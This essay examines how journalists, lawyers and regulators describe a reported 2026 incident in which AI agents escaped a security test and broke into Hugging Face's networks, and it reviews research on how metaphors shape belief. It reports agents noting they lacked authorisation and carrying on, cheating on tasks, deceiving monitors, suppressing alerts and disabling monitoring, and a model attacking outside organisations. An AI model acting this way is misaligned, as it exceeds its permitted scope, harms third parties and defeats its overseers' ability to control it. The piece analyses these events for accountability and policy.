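Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly cite these results, because makers keep getting behaviour they did not ask for. But in Kouremetis's study, a few sentences of instruction cut cheating by about three quarters, so a company that leaves out such precautions can't blame the result entirely on the nature of the technology.

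### The dispute over "rogue"

Many journalists used the word "rogue" to describe what happened in July. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), published by the Associated Press, said the company had "blamed rogue AI models". By September the agency was warning journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand" and advising them to explain who built a system and whom it could affect.

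Anika Collier Navaroli describes that warning in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* and argues that reporters who borrow the companies' humanlike language hide flaws that people designed into the systems. She compares the agents to a young relative who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password from the pattern used on an earlier holiday. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The comparison makes the story less dramatic but still includes a goal, because Navaroli says the child had "a ton of motivation". It also leaves open who should have been supervising.

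Higgins points to an 11 September analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whose headline attributes the breach to human decisions, not rogue AI. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the rogue story a distraction from the real problem. In *The Other AIs*, Houser (2026) borrows Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that lets people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. Houser argues that OpenAI should have admitted to making a weapon and committing a crime with it, but instead presented itself as the discoverer of a mysterious creature. Houser still accepts that the attack was a strong demonstration of a dangerous technology.

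A Foundation for American Innovation commentary defends describing the incident as an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue", because the agents reached Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. In this sense "rogue" means unauthorised and doesn't settle who is to blame. People would call an elephant that tramples a village rogue even if its keeper was at fault for leaving the gate open.

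The cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward rejects the word because "It was asked to do something, and it did it" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*). That reason goes too far. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a particular program through a particular flaw, but nobody told them "to leave the building", as KQED puts it.

### Could the agents themselves be to blame?

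The best evidence for treating the agents as culprits is that many of them wrote that they had no authorisation and then carried on. A note like that would help convict a human burglar. But a conviction is meant to achieve something, such as compensating the victim or discouraging the next offender. The agents own nothing that could compensate a victim, and each run had ended before anyone could have accused the agent.

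Courts have tried nonhuman culprits before. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy convicted a sow of killing a five-year-old boy and had it hanged, but spared its six piglets for lack of evidence. Punishing an animal does not fix the faulty enclosure that let it out.

Even if the agents were as blameworthy as the interns in Goedecke's comparison, OpenAI wouldn't escape liability, because employers generally answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when they disobey orders. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had given its drivers written instructions not to obstruct other buses, but the court still held it liable because the driver was doing the company's business when he broke its rule. OpenAI's instruction to use only the specified flaw resembles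 the bus company's rule.

A company might prefer to compare its agents to intruders. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), somebody blocked a washbasin on an upper floor of a Melbourne building and left the tap running, which ruined the stock of a tenant below. The court excused the building's owner because an unknown stranger had caused the flood on purpose. Calling agents "rogue" comes closest to a legal defence when it likens them to this stranger. But the owner had not invited the vandal in and had no control over him, whereas OpenAI trained and ran its agents.

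### California and Brussels

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI's model testing was flawed and lacked proper oversight (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). Bonta called the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. He told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

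Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its safety. In 2017 a California appeals court applied the concept to companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was poisonous. The companies' knowledge was important, and the case did not depend on the product having intentions. Bonta's office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026) that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". This resembles the reasoning in *Rylands*, where the person who keeps the dangerous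 thing bears the risk.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single out one company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since July the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may justify suing other companies too, but it also makes the danger look more foreseeable. An American court rejected a similar excuse in 1932, in a case about tugboats that had no working radios and lost their barges in a storm that forecasts had predicted. Few tugs carried reliable sets at the time, and the judge held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

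Other states have taken the same position. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena in August over the company's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said that OpenAI managed a security test so badly that it let "its powerful tool infiltrate and learn from" other networks. Bird mixes the comparisons by calling the AI a tool and describing it as an infiltrator, but she clearly blames OpenAI.

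The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic faces a possible investigation because its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, allows fines of up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

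The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but some legal experts doubt that the law covers them. The choice of comparison affects when a rule takes effect. A rule modelled on faulty products applies once a company puts something on the market, and the July agents did their damage before then. A rule modelled on Rylands's reservoir would already apply during testing, just as it would apply to a reservoir as soon as the owner began to fill it.

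### Why a regulator still has to describe the tiger

Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who start from a model's behaviour "risk building the company's defense for it". They want inquiries to start from management's decisions, and they say there is no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. Their warning is justified if an investigation stops at the behaviour, because the company can then present the incident as something nobody could have expected.

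But a regulator can't judge the decisions without describing the behaviour. A wooden fence is adequate for sheep but reckless for a tiger, so an inspector can't tell whether a keeper is careful without considering what the animal does. English judges traditionally made liability depend on how the animal was known to behave. The keeper of a tiger paid for any harm it did, while the owner of a dog paid only if the owner knew that the dog tended to bite. A record of earlier bites therefore helped the victim's case.

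California's lawsuit uses the models' conduct to support its claim that OpenAI knew what it was keeping, although a reader could take the account for a description of a culprit. Boone quotes the complaint, in which Bonta says that OpenAI's models cheat on tasks, try to deceive their monitors and carry out cyberattacks on third parties. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

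The timeline by Nguyen and colleagues does the same. Its entry for 26 May records what an agent did and that OpenAI's staff left the system running. Without the agent's action, there would have been nothing wrong with leaving it running.

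## What a comparison does to the people who hear it

Lawyers have to defend the comparisons they make in court, but someone reading about the July break-in gets whichever comparison the journalist chose. Patel and Seth argued over such words because both thought the choice would affect what readers believed. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors affect people's beliefs, mostly on topics other than AI, and found fairly small effects.

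### Crime as a beast or a virus

In the best-known experiments, people read about crime in an invented city called Addison. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report and asked what the city should do. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. Of those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

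Researchers often measure an effect like this with Cohen's w, which is zero if the wording makes no difference. The students' answers give a w of about 0.18, between the conventional values for a small effect (0.1) and a medium one (0.3). Only 3 per cent of the students said the metaphor had influenced them, and most cited the crime figures.

In a second experiment, a single word produced the effect, but only if it described crime. When people had to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report containing neither word, the two groups' answers did not differ. When the metaphor was in the report's first sentence, 40 per cent of "beast" readers and 22 per cent of "virus" readers chose to find out more about the police or prisons, but there was no reliable difference when it was in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people use a metaphor to interpret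 whatever they read after it. If that is right, calling an AI agent "rogue" should affect readers more in a headline than in the final paragraph.

### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the test with a third version of the report, which called crime a "problem". They ran four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants, and the metaphor made no difference in any of them. They asked people to rank five policies and scored each person's top two from 0 (both reforms) to 2 (both enforcement). In the largest experiment, the average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the problem version.

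Reading about crime changed people's minds, whatever the report called it. In the first experiment, in Dutch, the average score rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards. In the second, in English, it rose from 0.75 to 1.15.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), concentrating on one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch schemes, which both teams had counted as enforcement. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people in the earlier research had rated these schemes 59 on average, but by 2014 the average was 37. Counting the schemes as reform changed the result of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues. Among people who had read the original text, 52 per cent of "beast" readers and 58 per cent of "virus" readers had put an enforcement policy first, the opposite of what the theory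 predicted. After the change, "beast" readers were about 5 percentage points more likely than "virus" readers to choose enforcement.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky had a good reason to recode the answers, because they had new ratings, but they did so after the two teams had disagreed. The result changes direction depending on how one ambiguous policy is classified, so it is weak evidence for either side.

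Thibodeau and Boroditsky also ran a cleaner test, in which 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. Patrols were chosen by 61 per cent of those who read the "beast" version and 53 per cent of those who read the "virus" version. They reported an effect size (w) of 0.09 and a probability of about 4 per cent that such a result would occur by chance. However, they calculated that probability by testing whether more than half of all the answers matched the metaphor. Comparing the two groups directly gives a probability of about 8 per cent.

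Political party made a much bigger difference, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols. In 2011 the same researchers had reported that metaphors mattered more than party. Judging by the later work, the choice of metaphor probably changes the answers of fewer than one reader in ten. The effect could be larger for AI agents, because people may have less settled opinions about them than about crime, but these experiments didn't test that.

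People who forget a metaphor may still be influenced by it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky first reported this in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013). In the later data, about a third of participants could not recall whether they had read "beast" or "virus", yet their choices fitted the metaphor about as well as everyone else's. So readers who are sure that a journalist's wording hasn't affected them may be wrong.

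### Share prices that climb or fall

Research on stock-market commentary comes closer to the choice between describing AI as a boulder and describing it as an agent. A commentator may say that the Nasdaq, an index of share prices, "climbed higher" or "dropped off a cliff". Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, call "climbed higher" an agent metaphor, because it describes the price as if it were a person or animal acting on purpose. They call "dropped off a cliff" an object metaphor, because it describes the price as a thing that outside forces push around.

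Students at Cornell University saw six days of Nasdaq prices, three rising and three falling. Each student saw the prices in either a graph or a table, with a commentator's description that used agent metaphors, object metaphors or neither. The students then predicted the next day's closing price on a scale from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher). The figures below are the average prediction after rising days minus the average after falling days, so a higher figure means a stronger expectation that the trend would continue.

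| Commentary | Prices shown as a graph | Prices shown as a table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent metaphors | 1.51 | 1.05 |
| Object metaphors | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| No metaphors | 0.42 | 0.93 |

When the commentary came with a graph, students who read agent metaphors expected much more strongly than the others that the trend would continue, but when it came with a table, the commentary made no reliable difference. Overall, agent metaphors accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in the students' own predictions, after excluding variation due to the other factors in the experiment. Economists have found that one day's market trend does not predict the next day's, so the stronger expectation was a mistake. The sample was small. Morris and colleagues report 64 students, although their statistical tests imply about 108.

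The students may have pictured the index as something alive that would keep going, or they may have taken "climbed" as a hint that the commentator expected a further rise. Morris and colleagues reject the second explanation because a hint should work equally well beside a table or a graph. But the difference between graphs and tables was not statistically reliable for the students' own predictions. The effect on those predictions also disappeared once the researchers allowed for what students thought the commentator expected. The hint therefore remains a plausible explanation. It could apply to AI too, because readers of a story about scheming agents may conclude only that the journalist is worried.

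Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of market indices from a CNBC programme in the first half of 2000 and found that agent metaphors were more common on days when the market rose, and object metaphors on days when it fell. The researchers attribute this to our experience of nature, where something that moves uphill is usually alive, while something that moves downhill could be a rock. They also cite evidence that even infants see a moving shape as acting when it rises over an obstacle. For the same reason, journalists might use agent metaphors for software that gets past a barrier, whatever they believe about AI.

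An agent metaphor misleads people into expecting a trend in the Nasdaq to continue, because nothing in the index is trying to keep it going. The July agents often looked for another route when one failed, so a reader who expected them to keep going would often have been right. Agent metaphors could therefore improve people's predictions about AI agents.

### What people say AI is like

Metaphors for AI have changed quickly. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They collected about 11,800 usable answers in 12 separate months between May 2023 and August 2024, from samples that matched the US population, and sorted most answers into 20 main metaphors. The most common were a tool and a brain, at about 10 per cent each, and a search engine, at 9 per cent. Only 0.5 per cent of answers compared AI to a thief.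 Boulders and avalanches were not among the 20, so the comparisons specialists argue about are not the ones most people use.

The researchers counted an answer as humanlike if a language model assigned a higher probability to "he" or "she" than to "it" in the same sentence. For example, "he is a teacher" is more likely than "it is a teacher". By this measure, humanlike metaphors became 34 per cent more common over the period. Comparisons to a friend, a teacher or an assistant increased, while comparisons to a computer or a search engine declined. The metaphors also implied 41 per cent more warmth, meaning friendliness and care, but 8 per cent less competence.

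In a survey by Cheng and colleagues, people's metaphors for AI helped to predict how much they trusted it. Age, gender, race, the date and use of AI tools explained 12 per cent of the differences in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 per cent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. The survey can't show whether the metaphors affect trust, because people who already distrust AI companies may choose "thief" for that reason.

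In an earlier experiment (2020), Pranav Khadpe and colleagues gave 260 people a conversational assistant and varied the warmth and competence implied by the metaphor describing it. Gupta, Atef and colleagues report in *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (2024) that people were less willing to adopt the assistant when the metaphor made it sound more competent, but that a warm metaphor made them more willing to cooperate with it and keep talking. Metaphors that implied competence may have raised expectations that the assistant then failed to meet.

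None of these studies varied the description of an AI incident, but the July break-in would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give everyone the same facts, with one version saying that the agents "spilled through" a gap in the sandbox and another that they "found their way through" it. They could then ask whether closing that gap would have ended the attack, and who should pay for the damage. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of size w with two equal groups, the number of participants needed is roughly:

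N = 7.85 ÷ w²

The experiment would need about 240 people if the effect is as large as in the first crime experiment, where w was 0.18, but nearly 1,000 if w is 0.09. The researchers could also stop the story on 10 July and ask readers what the agents did next. Investigators have reconstructed what happened, so the experiment would then test which description leads to more accurate predictions, as well as which one changes people's opinions.

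### Why people who know better still say "it wants"

Many engineers who insist that a language model has no mind still complain that it "wants" to use the wrong file. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026), which was published as a hypothesis, offers an explanation. During human evolution, anything that spoke fluently and responded to what people said had a body to keep alive, so such speech was a reliable sign of somebody with intentions. Language models produce the same kind of speech without a body, and our brains still respond as if somebody with intentions were speaking. On this view, the response is understandable because the rule it follows had never failed before.

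The hypothesis yields a testable prediction that people's tendency to treat a system as humanlike will depend on the signs it gives, not on what they believe about it. A reader who fully accepts that the July agents felt nothing should still find it hard to read "OH MY GOD!" as mere text. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, reports some related evidence that people can attribute a mind to a system without being aware that they are doing so. It also reports that people generally attribute more of a mind to machines that look more human, which suggests that a humanlike body matters as well as speech, although the effect Macrine describes does not require one.

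A simpler explanation is that people keep saying "it wants" because the phrase helps them predict what a machine will do, as it did with chess computers long before machines could hold a conversation. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving people two versions of the same agent that take identical actions, one that chats in the first person and one that only prints a list of commands. People should describe both versions in much the same way if usefulness is the whole explanation, but if Macrine is right, the chatty one should seem more humanlike even to people who know the two are otherwise identical.

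Seth, who campaigns against describing AI in human terms, corrected Patel's readers by telling them what the agents were. Macrine expects such education to achieve less than changing how the systems present themselves. A company could, for instance, stop its model from writing "I'm so excited!" in its working notes. That might make the notes less misleading without making the agent any less likely to break into something.

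### From a comparison to a policy

In a 2023 literature review, *AI is Like…*, the legal researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons people have used for AI and considered what policies they might suggest. He argued that comparisons matter when lawmakers decide what sort of problem a technology poses and when judges decide whether an old law covers it.

It is harder to show that a comparison caused a particular policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that US drug sentences became longer after Ronald Reagan declared a "war on drugs" in the 1980s. They also mention a Chicago programme, run by an epidemiologist, that tries to stop crime spreading from person to person as if it were a disease. But a president who already wants longer sentences has good reason to talk about war, and an epidemiologist would probably think of diseases anyway.

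Courts sometimes reject a comparison openly. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the US government argued that police could search an arrested person's phone without a warrant, as they could search a wallet. Chief Justice John Roberts replied that this was like saying "a ride on horseback is materially indistinguishable from a flight to the moon". The court required a warrant because, although both fit in a pocket, a phone holds far more private information than anybody could carry in a wallet.

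The post *analogy bank for ai safety* sets out the reasoning behind such arguments: cigarettes can do more harm than good, and governments regulate them; AI is similar to cigarettes in the relevant ways; so governments should regulate AI too. The weakest step is the claim that the similarities are relevant, which a listener can easily overlook if the comparison is vivid enough.

### The case against most AI risk analogies

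Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, accepts that analogies can explain an idea, but complains that people constantly treat them as evidence and choose them to suit their conclusions. One example is Ajeya Cotra's comparison of developing AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she did not choose a golden retriever.

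Either animal can show what someone means by a safe or unsafe pet. But to estimate how likely AI is to turn on its makers, one would need to consider every relevant case, including the retrievers, and explain why animals are relevant at all. Barnett would prefer people to argue directly from evidence about AI systems and detailed models of how they work.

Several commenters replied that nobody can do without analogies. One pointed to Barnett's own prediction that AI systems will be "born directly into our society", which makes them sound like children. Barnett answered that he had labelled this passage as a picture, not an argument. The commenter also made the stronger point that an open comparison is easier to challenge than a hidden one. Readers who are told that AI is like a child can ask in what way, but they may not notice the same comparison in a sentence about AI being born.

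Another commenter argued that people should judge an analogy by the point it is used to make, not by the object it mentions. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and nobody objects that a field can't be tied in a knot. This argument seems the best reply, because the same comparison can be good for one purpose and bad for another, as the boulder comparison is.

A third reply defended comparing AI to aliens on the grounds that people know almost nothing about aliens, so they are less likely to become overconfident. Barnett doubted this because the word makes many people think of a Hollywood monster bent on extermination. He has a point, and his objection also applies to the second reply, since an audience can take more from an analogy than the narrow point a speaker may have meant to make. One commenter's rule of thumb is to answer an analogy with a different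 one and then discuss which differences matter. This partly helps, because a listener who has heard about both the chimpanzee and the retriever has a reason to ask how to choose between them.

### Words with two meanings

Some technical terms contain hidden comparisons. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) examine words such as "hallucination", "reasoning", "alignment" and "agent", which have a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. Polysemy, or having several related meanings, is usually harmless. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from the everyday meaning but can claim to have meant the technical one if anyone objects. Their name for this is "glosslighting", and it applies even if the speaker doesn't intend to deceive anyone, as long as the effect on the audience is foreseeable.

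One of their examples is the research paper that popularized the term "chain of thought". The researchers wrote that they were leaving open whether the network was actually "reasoning", and they put the word in quotation marks. But the paper's title says, without quotation marks around the word, that their method "elicits reasoning" in language models. Someone who reads only the title gets the stronger claim, while anyone defending the paper can point critics to the caution in the text.

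"Alignment" can work the same way. It suggests to the public that an AI system shares human values, but a developer may only mean that the system scored well on a particular measure of people's preferences. A company that announces better alignment may be accurately reporting a higher score, but its customers can take the announcement as a promise about the system's values.

Some technical terms borrow everyday words without misleading anyone. Physicists use "work" to mean force multiplied by distance, and nobody thinks they are claiming that a falling rock makes an effort. LaCroix and colleagues have a stronger case about AI, because people are often arguing about whether it does things like "reasoning" in the everyday sense, and because companies gain when investors believe it does.

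People who play down AI can benefit from double meanings too. Seth wrote that agents follow their code, which is true in the narrow sense that a computer was executing a program. But many readers will take it to mean that a programmer wrote instructions for what the agents did, and nobody had. One check is to replace the ambiguous term with its technical definition and see whether the claim still sounds convincing. "We can read the model's thoughts" becomes "we can read the text that the model writes before its answer", and it is no longer obvious that we can tell from that text what the model will do.
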